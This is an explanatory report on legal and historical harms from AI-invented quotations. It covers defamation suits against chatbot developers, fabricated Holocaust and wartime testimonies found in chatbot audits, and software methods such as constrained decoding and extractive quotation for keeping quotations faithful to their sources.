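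Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, and four of its officers sued Google in 2025 after an AI Overview stated that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports that, according to the complaint, none of the linked sites mentioned such a lawsuit. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts because of the false claim, which would be far stronger evidence of damage than anything Walters had.

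Six months before he sued Google, Starbuck sued Meta over its chatbot's false statement that he took part in the Capitol riot. Claims Journal notes that he later dropped that case. He had settled with Meta in August 2025, agreeing to advise the company on political bias in its AI. A settlement sets no precedent, but this one shows that a developer may prefer a deal to a long dispute over what its chatbot wrote.

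### Do warnings protect the developer?

Developers routinely warn users that chatbots make mistakes, and they have used these warnings in two legal arguments. One is that a warned reader would not take the output as fact. The other is that warning users shows care, which counts against a finding of negligence or actual malice.

Walters tried to use the second argument against OpenAI. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, he said it was hard to imagine a defendant more aware that it was circulating false information. Cason was probably right to reject this as proof of actual malice. Knowing that some answers will be false is different from knowing that a particular one is. A newspaper editor, for example, knows that some of next year's articles will contain errors but doesn't know which ones.

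The argument about readers is less convincing. Readers can't tell from a general warning which sentence to doubt, and developers also encourage people to rely on these products for research. A newspaper could hardly avoid libel suits by printing "some of our stories may be wrong" on every page. Goldman observes that if a warning always kept an answer from counting as a statement of fact, this type of lawsuit would be pointless.

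AEI, a Washington think tank, sees a benefit in *Walters* because the ruling rewards AI companies for disclosing their products' faults. That incentive is useful, but it encourages warnings more directly than better products. Goldman sees a related problem in OpenAI's expert evidence. If a court judges care by normal industry practice, the largest company can more or less set its own standard, and smaller ones may struggle to meet it.

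Mealey's, in *Google* (2026), reports that Google argued in Keene's case in January that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts. According to Bot Mutiny, Durkin found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer appeared. Adams also refused to rely on Google's warnings without evidence of what they said, how prominent they were and who saw them. A short disclaimer under a search summary may therefore help Google's defense less than ChatGPT's repeated warnings to an experienced user helped OpenAI's.

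Warnings also don't travel with copied text, so readers of the Biharprabha article that misquoted Emily Bender never saw one.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most lawsuits over content that other people supply. *Are AI Overviews Creating New Risk of Libel for Search Engines?* (Nagel-Bennett, 2024) gives the example of a Google search for someone's name that leads to a libellous blog post. The person can sue the blog's publisher but cannot sue Google for linking to it.

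The protection doesn't cover content that a company helps to create. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information is an "information content provider", and can be liable for it. Business Law Today's *Beyond the Search Bar* (2024) explains that AI search tools may fall into this category because they no longer just point to other people's pages. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly suggested that AI-generated text could go beyond selecting or digesting what others had written, though comments made during argument aren't legally binding.

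Neither of the leading cases tested section 230. OpenAI did not raise it in its first motion in *Walters*, and it was not part of the ruling. None of Google's three arguments in *Starbuck* relied on it. The companies may think the defence would fail, or they may not want a court to rule on it while they have easier defences.

Section 230 could still apply to quotations a model copies. If a search tool reproduced the fake Jeff Bezos quotation word for word from an identified website, its developer could argue that the website had supplied the content. That argument is much weaker for a quotation the model composed.

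### A suit over an invented quotation

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot about a dam that the engineer Ruth Pell inspected, and the answer quotes her saying something she never said. She would first have to show that the quotation is defamatory, which would depend heavily on the words the model invented.

| Invented quotation | Would it probably be defamatory? |
|---|---|
| "I signed off the spillway without looking at it." | Yes, because it is an admission of professional misconduct |
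| "The people down there can look after themselves." | Possibly, because it makes her seem callous about public safety |
| "I would not let my children sleep below that dam." | Probably not, because it reads as a frank warning |
| "The council continues to struggle with maintenance." | No, because it is mild criticism of somebody else |

The last quotation is much like the one Gemini attributed to Bender, so she would probably have no defamation claim against Google. Many other bland quotations that models invent would probably not support a claim either.

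Suppose the chatbot produced the first quotation. The quotation names Pell, and the question about the dam identifies which Ruth Pell. She did not say it. But if she had approved the spillway without looking, the developer could argue that the quotation was substantially true.

Publication, which requires that the statement reach someone other than Pell, is easy to establish if the resident saved the conversation. If Pell discovered the quotation only by asking the chatbot about herself, she cannot yet show publication. Her own screenshot would not prove what other users saw, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. She would need the company's logs, which she could demand only if her complaint survived to discovery. Publication would be easier to prove if the quotation appeared in an AI Overview shown to many people who search for her name.

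The developer would then cite its warnings. Pell could reply that the resident, unlike Riehl, had no special knowledge of the subject and had not previously caught the chatbot in errors. The quotation marks would help her, and so would a link to a real council meeting, even if its transcript did not contain the quoted words.

#### If Pell is a private person

As a private person, Pell would usually need to prove negligence, which Walters failed to do. Pell would need an expert to explain what a reasonable developer could have done. For example, software can check that a quotation appears in a retrieved transcript before displaying the quotation. If competitors already did this at little cost and the defendant did not, a jury might find the defendant negligent. The argument would be harder if the model had answered from memory, because there would have been no transcript to search.

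She would also need evidence of injury. The best evidence would be a lost contract, particularly if the client could testify that they had read the quotation. Distress could also count, as it did in *Starbuck*. For a statement on a matter of public concern, such as the safety of a dam, she would have to prove actual malice to get presumed or punitive damages.

#### If Pell is a public figure

Pell might not qualify for the easier standard. American courts sometimes treat people who join a public debate as public figures on that subject, as Cason did with Walters. An engineer who only reported to a council would probably remain a private figure, but one who campaigned for years to have the dam repaired might not. This rule is awkward for misquoted experts, because being well known on a subject can make a model less likely to abstain and can also make a court more likely to call them public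 figures.

As a public figure, Pell would have to prove that somebody at the company acted with actual malice. This can be fairly simple against a human author, since anyone who makes up a quotation knows it is false. But nobody at an AI company chooses a chatbot's words, and usually nobody there has seen them. The developer will therefore have a good defence to the first false quotation, unless courts treat the system's design as reckless.

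Notice could change that. If Pell sent the developer the exact words, proof that she never said them and a copy of the conversation, and the chatbot then repeated the quotation, she could argue that the company knew it was false. Starbuck and Keene are both relying on this argument. It is weaker if the chatbot stops repeating that quotation and invents another, because a company that knows one quotation is false does not necessarily know that the next one is. But if the company had ignored a series of complaints, its claim not to have known would be less believable.

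#### Suing whoever reprinted it

Pell might have a better claim against a newspaper that copied the quotation. A newspaper chooses what to print, its readers see no chatbot warning and its editors could have called her. Publication would also be clear. If the reporter didn't open a freely available transcript, Pell could fairly easily explain the negligence to a jury. Actual malice would still be hard to prove, because a reporter who honestly trusted a chatbot may have been careless without being reckless.

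### Claims that do not depend on reputation

Many US states recognise a privacy claim called false light, for giving wide publicity to a false impression of someone that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The impression doesn't have to damage the person's reputation. An invented quotation in which a grieving mother forgives her son's killer might qualify, even though readers would admire her for it. Tennessee's Supreme Court recognised false light in *West v. Media General*, the decision that Adams cited on emotional distress.

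A false light claim requires wide publicity, and a single private chat would rarely count. The quotation must also portray the person in a highly offensive way, which a bland remark about software would not do. On matters of public interest, the person may also have to prove that the developer knew the quotation was false or was reckless about whether it was. Some states, including Texas and Florida, don't recognise false light claims.

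British law gives people a more specific right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them. In *Moore v News of the World* (1972), the singer Dorothy Squires sued over a first-person newspaper article published under her name. She had spoken to the reporter but not written the article, and she objected to words it attributed to her. A jury awarded her £4,300 for libel and, under an earlier version of this right, £100 for false attribution.

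The right not to have a work falsely attributed to you is now part of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 and doesn't require damage to reputation. It would apply to a complete article that a chatbot wrote under a real journalist's name, such as those that ran under Christiane Amanpour's byline. A single invented sentence may be too short to count as a literary work, so the right probably wouldn't cover most false quotations.

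### Defamation in Germany, England and Canada

German law is more favourable to people who mainly want a false statement to stop. A court there can order a defendant not to repeat it without finding that anybody was careless.

German judges have begun to apply such rules to AI companies. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely claimed that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. In 2026 another German court ruled against Google over an AI Overview about the publisher Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond. *Google Found Responsible for AI Generated Search Results* reports that people who searched for either name with the word "scam" saw a summary that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. The system had confused the publishers with other companies.

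The court ordered Google to remove the statements or pay a fine. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google was challenging the ruling in June, so it may not stand. The ruling concerns an accusation, as the American cases do. But the Federal Constitutional Court's 1980 rulings protect people even from false quotations that do not dishonour them, so Bender would probably have had a more plausible claim in Germany than in California.

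In England and Canada, a person suing for defamation generally doesn't have to prove fault, which would be the hardest requirement for a misquoted public figure to meet in the United States. The defendant has to establish a defence, such as truth. However, English law requires proof that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the person's reputation, and few bland quotations would meet that test.

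A minor Canadian ruling deals with responsibility for chatbots, though not with defamation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own website to advise its own customers, so the case offers little guidance on the liability of a developer whose general-purpose model misquotes a stranger.

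### Data-protection complaints

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. A false quotation should count as inaccurate personal data, because a claim about what a named person said is information about that person. The person misquoted can complain to a regulator without paying for a lawsuit, and doesn't need to show damage to reputation, negligence or actual malice.

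The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI on this basis. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block it by filtering all information about the person. The second, in March 2025, was on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile. ChatGPT had falsely described him as convicted of murdering two of his sons, in an answer that also gave his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

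Neither complaint involved a quotation, but the first shows why correction is difficult. A newspaper can replace a false sentence in its archive, but a language model may have no stored sentence to replace because it generates the quotation again each time, perhaps in different words. Blocking the person's name would stop the chatbot from giving real quotations as well as false ones.

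## What do invented testimonies do to the memory of atrocities?

Invented testimonies put false evidence beside the true accounts of people who lived through an atrocity, and can make the perpetrators seem less guilty. Researchers have found chatbots inventing witnesses to Holocaust massacres, and users have found them making Nazi leaders sound remorseful. The damage is harder to establish because the main studies document what chatbots wrote, but not whether readers believed it or deniers used it.

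### Why survivors' words matter

Perpetrators' records can show how they organised a killing, but are a poor guide to the victims' lives. *Digital Dybbuks and virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) cites the view of Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, that testimony restores the victims' humanity in a way other sources rarely can.

During the war, Jews in the ghettos of occupied Poland secretly collected evidence, and in 1946 David Boder recorded more than a hundred interviews with survivors. Courts and historians at first gave such accounts less weight than documents. That changed in the 1960s, largely because of the Jerusalem trial of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, where spoken testimony counted as much as documents. Large video archives followed, including one the Shoah Foundation began in 1994.

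In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI is preserving Holocaust survivor stories. But should it be trusted?* (2026), Masha Pearl, who runs a charity for survivors, writes that survivors choose what to tell and what to withhold, and that this choice is part of their testimony. An invented sentence can therefore misrepresent a survivor even if everything in it is historically accurate. Emily Bell could tell a reporter that she had never said the words attributed to her in Peter Vandermeersch's newsletter, but most Holocaust survivors are dead and cannot correct the record, and if the survivor is also invented, there is no speaker who could object.

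*AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a paper for UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, uses "Holocaust denial" to mean any attempt to claim that the Holocaust did not happen. It uses "distortion" to mean intentional efforts to excuse or minimise the Holocaust, for example by lowering the number of victims or hiding who was responsible. A chatbot does not set out to excuse anyone, so its errors are not distortion under this definition until a person uses them that way, but they can still mislead readers in the same direction.

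Some inventions add false crimes to the history of an atrocity instead of denying or minimising it. Makhortykh reports that ChatGPT described a "Holocaust by drowning", in which the Nazis and their collaborators murdered Jews en masse in rivers and lakes. No such campaign took place. The phrase seems to be modelled on "Holocaust by bullets", a name for the mass shootings.

### Witnesses invented by Bard

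The UNESCO paper also warns that Bard, Gemini's predecessor, made up witness quotations to support false accounts of massacres. The evidence comes from an audit by Makhortykh and two colleagues, so the paper and the audit are not independent. *High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) gives the fuller account.

In September 2023, researchers asked Bard, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. They asked each question in English, Ukrainian and Russian, which produced 666 answers. The questions covered the Holocaust and the killing of Poles and Ukrainians, and many were about subjects the Russian government uses to demonise Ukrainians. The researchers started a new chat for every question and compared the answers with the work of Western and Ukrainian experts.

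The best combination of chatbot and language agreed fully with the experts only about half the time. Bard in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian did so around 30% of the time or less.

More than half of Bard's answers also contained hallucinations, although none of the questions had asked for invented material. These ranged from wrong dates to wholly invented narratives, with quotations from witnesses or testimonies that did not exist. The problem was worst in Ukrainian, where Bard claimed that Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader who collaborated with the Nazis for a time, had personally rejected Nazi ideas. Other inventions could serve the opposite side of the political dispute, because they included testimony that falsely implicated Ukrainians in killings, as Russian propaganda does.

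The "more than half" figure counts an answer with one wrong date the same as an answer with an invented survivor, so it does not measure how often chatbots produce false testimony. Makhortykh and colleagues do not report invented witnesses separately, and the UNESCO paper describes such inventions as occasional. The researchers also asked each of the three chatbots, all now obsolete, each question only once per language, although a chatbot can answer differently each time.

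According to the UNESCO paper, Bard made up testimonies when asked about less familiar events. Its answers about the 1941 massacres in Liubar, for instance, included details from Babyn Yar, where the Germans killed around 33,000 Jews that September. The chatbots were generally least accurate on atrocities against Ukrainians, and none of ChatGPT's Ukrainian-language answers on that subject was fully correct.

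Much of the missing evidence exists but is not online. In a chapter of *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026), Abigail Potter of the Library of Congress writes that major libraries have typically digitised less than 10% of their collections, and archives and museums even less. A model is therefore most likely to lack testimony about obscure massacres, and a reader who doubts an invented account of one may have to visit an archive to check it.

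### Newer models and other genocides

Models released a year later rarely gave a denialist answer to a direct question, except in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Mixtral 8x22B in November 2024. For each of four atrocities, they wrote nine questions based on themes in denialist writing and asked them in English and one other language. One question was whether Jews had invented the Holocaust for financial and political profit. The models had to answer yes or no and explain why.

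| Atrocity | Second language | Answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holodomor, the 1932–33 famine in Soviet Ukraine | Ukrainian | 90 | 2 |
| Holocaust | German | 90 | 5 |
| Genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda, 1994 | French | 90 | 10 |
| Cambodian genocide, 1975–79 | Khmer | 100 | 20 |

In total, 37 of the 370 answers were wrong. The figure for Rwanda is the total minus the other three. Cambodia has ten extra answers because the researchers asked two of the Khmer questions twice, once with the standard word for "Vietnamese" and once with a derogatory one. When they repeated the whole test four months later, 96% of the yes-or-no answers were the same.

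Few of the errors outside Cambodia amounted to denial. Gemini's answer in German was that an estimate of 80,000 deaths at the Majdanek camp was exaggerated because the precise figure was 78,000. Eight of the ten errors on Rwanda came from what Ulloa and colleagues call something of a trick question, which asked whether an international tribunal had convicted Théoneste Bagosora of conspiracy to commit genocide. The tribunal convicted him of genocide but not of conspiracy.

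The other two errors on Rwanda show how accuracy and official memory can conflict. Asked whether Tutsis committed genocide against Hutus in eastern Zaire in 1996 and 1997, Llama answered that Tutsi forces had committed atrocities there and that people still debated the word "genocide". Ulloa and colleagues marked this answer wrong but concede that it is "not inaccurate". They add that Rwanda's government treats any mention of such atrocities as denial of the genocide against the Tutsi. A developer who trained a model to avoid everything a government calls denial could suppress true testimony from other victims.

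The Khmer results are more worrying, with 18 of 55 answers wrong, compared with 2 of 45 in English. Llama repeated a claim common among Cambodian nationalists, that the Vietnamese were responsible for the genocide. Claude rejected the word "genocide" on the grounds that the Khmer Rouge had not set out to kill a particular ethnic group. Most of the deaths do not meet the legal definition of genocide, but a tribunal found that the regime had committed genocide against the Vietnamese and Cham minorities.

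Some of these errors reflect a poor grasp of the language. Mixtral answered one question with "Angkor Wat", the name of a temple, and most of the answers that improved in the repeat test were Mixtral's in Khmer. Models do not always answer badly in small languages, since they did about as well in Ukrainian as in English. The published answer key also appears to contain a mistake. It gives "no" as the answer to whether the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Vietnamese in Cambodia, which contradicts the tribunal's finding. If the researchers scored answers against that key, they marked some correct ones as wrong.

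Ulloa and colleagues read the explanations only when the yes-or-no answer was wrong, so their test does not measure invented testimony. A model could have correctly rejected a denialist claim, supported its answer with an invented survivor and passed.

*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) tested invented personal history in a setting unrelated to atrocities. It compared AI-written autobiographical entries with the documented life of the one person they described. Models had written the entries in the summer of 2025, and the central scene failed verification in 96.7% of them, though some of those scenes may have happened without leaving a record. Current models from two companies then received the same inputs with no records to draw on, and they failed on every day sampled. The study covers only one person, but it suggests that newer models still invent scenes when asked for a life story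 and given no evidence.

In an essay in the collection by Lee and colleagues, the historian Todd Presner and his team at the University of California, Los Angeles report that models often describe well-documented events accurately but may make up plausible names and accounts when sources are thin. The team calls the result "Holocaust vibe", meaning text that feels right to a reader but has no basis in evidence. It tends to include stock phrases such as "humanity's darkest chapter", a tidy moral and a hopeful ending.

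The essay gives no estimate of how often this happens, and its claim that models are accurate only by coincidence is too strong for systems that look things up. But the pattern it describes matches the findings of the audit in Ukraine. More than half of ChatGPT's answers in English and Russian contained moralising statements, and Bard's answers often ended with a lesson about remembering the past. An invented testimony in this style could be easier to read and more comforting than a real one, so a teacher choosing a short extract for a class might well prefer it.

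### Three ways to help deniers

Deniers can use a false detail to attack a true account, with or without AI. Ulloa and colleagues put the death toll of the Holodomor at between 3.9 and 7 million, and report that people often cite an inflated figure of ten million. A denier can easily correct anyone who repeats the higher number, then suggest that everything else is exaggerated too. The models that generated the false claim that Bagosora was convicted of conspiracy made a similar mistake. Critics of the Rwandan government's account already cite the lack of such a conviction as evidence that nobody planned the genocide.

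An invented witness could do more damage, because if a museum quoted one, a denier who discovered the invention could ask how many other survivors were made up. Kozlovski and Makhortykh worry that errors by an AI version of a survivor would erode trust in survivors' accounts. Invented testimonies are well documented, and it is reasonable to fear that deniers could exploit them, but none of these studies describes a denier doing so.

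Chatbots that impersonate perpetrators and excuse their actions are better documented. In January 2023 an app called Historical Figures offered conversations with more than 20,000 people from the past, including Hitler, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbot Sparks Outrage for Simulating Conversations with Hitler* (2023). The app used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Asked about his legacy, the simulated Heinrich Himmler, who directed the Holocaust, answered, "Unfortunately, my actions went much further than I intended." The UNESCO paper reports that the simulated Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, claimed he had tried to prevent violence against Jews.

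Kozlovski and Makhortykh object that the first answer turns Himmler from an active perpetrator into a negligent leader. If a person had written it to defend him, it would fit the definition of distortion. Users knew they were talking to a simulation, so few would have mistaken the answer for a real quotation, but a student could still have taken it as a fair summary of what Himmler thought. According to the history site Bunk, the app's developer, Chadda, saw the app as a rough draft of an educational tool.

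Israel National News reported about 9,000 downloads of the app but more than 6 million views of posts that mentioned it, some with screenshots of the conversations. Many people who viewed these posts saw the app's answers alongside criticism or ridicule. One user quoted in The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* joked that they had learned Himmler "regrets everything he did". These reports show that the app excused Nazi leaders, but they contain no evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

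A denier can also cast doubt on a real recording by suggesting that AI generated it. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend". The UNESCO paper warns that it might help deniers more than fake testimonies would.

Fakes that could feed such doubts exist. Ynetnews reports that fabricated pictures of the liberation of Auschwitz circulate on social media. In January 2026, a German network of digital historians warned in an open letter that AI-generated content on the Nazi period erodes trust in authentic documents.

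It is harder to find out whether people who see these fakes begin to doubt real evidence. For *Ergebnisbericht zu AI Slop*, a report for the Neuengamme concentration camp memorial, Possin collected AI-generated posts and all their comments, where such doubts might appear. But the collection was exploratory, and Possin gave priority to posts connected with Neuengamme and limited the number from any one account, so it can't show how common such doubts are.

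Archives collected much of their testimony decades before anyone could generate a convincing fake. Boder's interviews, for example, date from 1946. An archivist who can document when a recording arrived can answer the accusation that AI made it, but someone who sees a short clip on social media has no such record to consult.

### Recorded answers and generated ones

Museums already let visitors question survivors who are absent or dead. For Dimensions in Testimony, a project of the USC Shoah Foundation, survivors answered a long list of questions on camera. When a visitor asks a question, software plays the closest recorded reply. Eva Kor, who survived medical experiments at Auschwitz as a child, recorded her answers in 2016 and died in 2019. If none of her answers fits a visitor's question, the software plays a clip in which she asks for the question to be rephrased or says she has no comment.

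A generated avatar would instead use a language model to write new answers. Kozlovski and Makhortykh imagine one that speaks in a synthetic copy of a survivor's voice, rephrasing the survivor's testimony and answering questions the survivor never discussed.

| What happens | Recorded answers | Generated answers |
|---|---|---|
| The survivor answered this question | The visitor hears the original reply | The visitor may hear a reworded version |
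| The survivor never answered it | The visitor hears a request to rephrase, or "no comment" | The visitor may hear an invented reply |
| The software misunderstands the question | The visitor hears real words that answer a different question | The visitor hears generated words that answer a different question |

Recorded systems therefore prevent fabricated quotations but can still mislead. Suppose a visitor asks Kor whether she forgave her neighbours, and the software plays a clip about forgiving the Nazis. She said every word, but not in answer to that question. In the collection by Lee and colleagues, Victoria Grace Richardson-Walden objects to both kinds of system because they simulate a conversation. She would rather use AI to sort and analyse large collections of historical material.

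A writer whose essay appears on Bunk asked SchoolAI's chatbot version of Anne Frank how she had felt in Auschwitz. The writer knew that Frank's diary ends before she reached the camp. The chatbot replied in the first person that she had felt "afraid and alone" but had tried to hold on to hope. Frank may well have felt afraid and alone, but she left no account of Auschwitz for the chatbot to draw on, and the hopeful turn is typical of the style that Presner's team describes. SchoolAI warned the user that the chatbot might not be a perfect recreation. In another exchange that Kozlovski and Makhortykh describe, the chatbot avoided blaming the Nazis for Frank's death and suggested focusing on the lessons of history.

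### Should anyone build a generated survivor?

The best argument for generated avatars is that soon no survivors will be alive to answer questions. In a Longreads essay (2025), an AI researcher and survivor's grandchild describes visiting a hologram of a survivor and longing to speak to a grandmother who had died. Recorded systems offer something close to a conversation, but only on subjects an interviewer thought to raise.

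They also favour people who were children during the Holocaust, because few older survivors lived long enough to take part. Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest that AI could present the work of writers such as Primo Levi, who left a large body of text but never sat for this kind of recording. It could also leave out graphic details for young children, or draw attention to survivors whose accounts few people know.

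The main objection is that a survivor can't meaningfully agree to say things that nobody has written yet. Someone might consent to the project and still have rejected a particular answer. Kor publicly forgave the Nazis in her own name, which many other survivors found hard to accept. A model trained on many testimonies might tone down this unusual position, or exaggerate it until little else about her remained. It might also extend her forgiveness to the killers in Rwanda, although she may have meant to forgive only what was done to her.

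Most people who died in the Holocaust left no testimony, so a model would have to build an avatar's words from what survivors said. Such avatars would make the dead sound like survivors and hide the fact that the killers destroyed the victims' accounts along with them. Pearl argues that gaps in testimony are facts to honour and that inventing the missing parts replaces memory. Her charity helped develop a hologram that gives recorded answers, so she has a stake in that approach, but her argument does not depend on it.

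Kozlovski and Makhortykh assess avatars against five conditions proposed by the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm. The person portrayed must consent, the avatar must have some value, users must know what they are talking to, the makers must reduce the risks, and the situation must not require a real human presence. They think a survivor's avatar could meet most of these conditions, but consent and risk remain serious problems. They still want museums and educators to lead the experimenting, because they believe nobody can work out good safeguards without real prototypes and these groups are better equipped to recognise the ethical problems. In Politik & Kultur, Makhortykh, who documented Bard's invented witnesses, also supports more responsive survivor avatars if their makers develop them responsibly.

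One safeguard they propose would let the avatar say "I" only when quoting the survivor's testimony directly, and require a disclaimer before anything else. Their example begins, "Although I did not work as a Sonderkommando", referring to the prisoners whom the Nazis forced to work at the gas chambers, then cites another person's experience. This is more honest than inventing testimony without a disclaimer. But the disclaimer also puts words the survivor never said into a copy of the survivor's voice, and a listener could easily forget it by the end of the answer.

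They also consider having the avatar refer to the survivor in the third person, as in "Eva mentioned", and note that this would make the experience less immersive. The change still seems worthwhile. A separate narrator could play Kor's recorded answers, explain what other witnesses reported and tell visitors when she had never addressed a question. The narrator could still get facts wrong, but visitors would not mistake those errors for Kor's testimony. The same approach would work for Levi. An actor or a synthetic voice could read his published sentences aloud, word for word.

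## Does quoting only from a supplied source stop the invention?

Giving a model the source makes invented quotations less common, but it rules out invented wording only if software copies the words or checks them against the source. Even an exact quotation can be attributed to the wrong speaker, leave out a condition or repeat a mistake in the source.

### Supplying a source or adding a link

*A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways for a model to give sources. It can name them from memory, read retrieved documents before it answers, or answer first and then look for documents that support what it wrote. Only the second method gives the model text to copy quotations from as it writes its answer.

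A model can misquote a source it has been given, because it still generates the answer one token at a time. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, found that models often depart from a passage partway through copying it or continue past its end. Continuing past the end of a quotation is as bad as changing it, because it attributes the extra words to the speaker. These failures may explain some of the errors the EBU's audit found, in which assistants misquoted articles they cited.

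Adding links to a finished answer gives readers somewhere to check but doesn't change the wording. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had people check answers from seven systems to 480 questions. One system was Google's Gemini, which had a feature that could find links for an answer after writing it. Only 15% of Gemini's sentences had links that supported everything in them. The researchers' own systems chose quotations first and wrote the answer around them, and at least 95% of their citations supported some part of the sentence. Partial support is a looser measure, but Gemini did worse on it too.

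A link to the right article is also weak evidence that the quoted words appear in it, because finding a document and finding a passage are different skills. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), one change of method lowered the Qwen model's score for citing the right documents from 58 to 49 out of 100 but raised its score for citing the right passages from 6 to 24. The same change had the opposite effect on Gemma, a Google model.

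### Training a model to quote

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early DeepMind system that backed each answer with a quotation. It sent the question to Google Search, read the pages that came back, and wrote an answer followed by a passage from one of them. Special markers enclosed the passage, and between them software allowed only text that matched the page, a technique called constrained decoding. Without this constraint, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after a short round of training on good examples.

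Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to support it. The best versions of GopherCite wrote many answers to each question and kept the one that a second model scored highest. Their answers met both criteria for 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that needed an explanation. When GopherCite declined to answer the 30% of questions where its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

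Exact wording alone didn't make the quotations useful. A version of the model that had seen only a few examples, but used constrained decoding to quote word for word, gave passing answers to only 20.7% of the questions that needed an explanation. When software instead picked the sentences on the page most similar to the model's answer, the pass rate was 42.1%.

*When Copying Is Hard* presents CopyGen, a recent method related to constrained decoding. It predicts when to start copying and how far to go, then checks the passage token by token and keeps only the part that matches. Exact copying improved by an average of 35% across three models and four tasks. For example, an improvement of that size would raise a model's rate of exact copying from 40% to 54%, which still leaves many errors. Developers also need direct access to a model's token probabilities to constrain it, and *A Unifying Scheme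 for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) points out that they don't have this when they use a model through a company's API (its interface for other software).

Zhang, Marone and colleagues trained models to reproduce Wikipedia's wording from memory, with no supplied source to constrain the answer. Generating 32 answers without this training and keeping the one with the most overlap achieved much of the same gain, reaching 50.4% compared with 54.5% for the trained model, though it took far more computing. Training lowered scores by less than two points on each of four general tests. But because the reward counts matches of only 25 characters, "The dam will last ten years" would earn full credit even though it omits Ruth Pell's next words, "if you repair the spillway".

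### Checking the words against the source

A program can check a finished quotation without having to understand it:

1. Store each source as plain text, with an identifier and a position for every character.
2. Find the words between quotation marks in the answer, and the source that the answer gives for them.
3. Normalise both texts, so that line breaks and repeated spaces become single spaces, and different styles of dash or quotation mark become the same. Leave the words and numbers alone.
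4. Search the source for the quotation. If it contains an ellipsis, search for the parts on either side of it, in that order.
5. If the search succeeds, link to the position. If it fails, delete the quotation or ask the model to try again.

The program should standardize variant punctuation but not delete it, because "No, more money will help" and "No more money will help" are identical without the comma.

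Normalising matters more for some models than for others. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' test with clinical guidelines, 99.5% of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched the source character for character. Only 44.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's did, and another 23.9% passed once the program ignored differences in capitals, symbols and formatting.

Some systems use much looser comparisons. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which presents a tool for judging whether research papers are original, counts a quotation as verified if its matching score exceeds 0.6. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) labels a quotation "exact" if its similarity to a source passage is at least 0.8. The similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both texts. If a model reversed the meaning of Pell's sentence by changing it to "The dam will not last ten years if you repair the spillway", 55 characters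 would match and the score would be 110/114, or about 0.96, so the check would still label the quotation "exact".

The same formula can reject a perfect quotation. If a model correctly copied 100 characters from a passage of 1,000, the score would be 200/1,100, or about 0.18, and the published code would label the quotation inaccurate. Searching the passage for the quoted words avoids both problems.

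Asking another model to check is less reliable. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, describes a court filing that correctly cited a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, but attributed words to it that the opinion does not contain. To test whether models notice such mismatches, Verma took genuine legal citations and changed only the page number. Each model received the passage and the text of the wrong page, and had to decide whether the page supported the passage. Fourteen model configurations caught between 37% and 61% of the errors in court opinions, and between 52% and 83% in lawyers' briefs.

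One passage quoted a court as saying that statements "must be analyzed in context", but the cited page was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5, which was checking the citation, approved it and justified its decision by quoting words that weren't on the page either. In 92% of the passages with quotations that GPT-5 wrongly approved, the quoted words were missing from the page, an error that a text search would have caught.

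Telling the models to look for the quoted words helped them catch more errors, but it also made them flag more valid citations as wrong. On court opinions, GPT-5.4 caught 66% of the errors instead of 49%, while its false alarms rose from 16% to 23%. The errors were real quotations with the wrong page number, so the results don't measure how well models detect invented wording. They do suggest that developers should check quotations with a text search and use models only for judging paraphrases, which a text search can't handle.

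### Letting software copy the words

Extractive quotation goes further by never letting the model write the quotation. It starts with the same stored text:

1. Split the text into passages, usually sentences, and number them.
2. Give the model the question and the numbered passages, and ask it which numbers to quote.
3. Reject any number that doesn't exist.
4. Have software copy the chosen passages from storage into the answer and add the quotation marks.
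5. Identify the speaker in a separate step.

The model may choose a bad passage, but it can't change a word of it.

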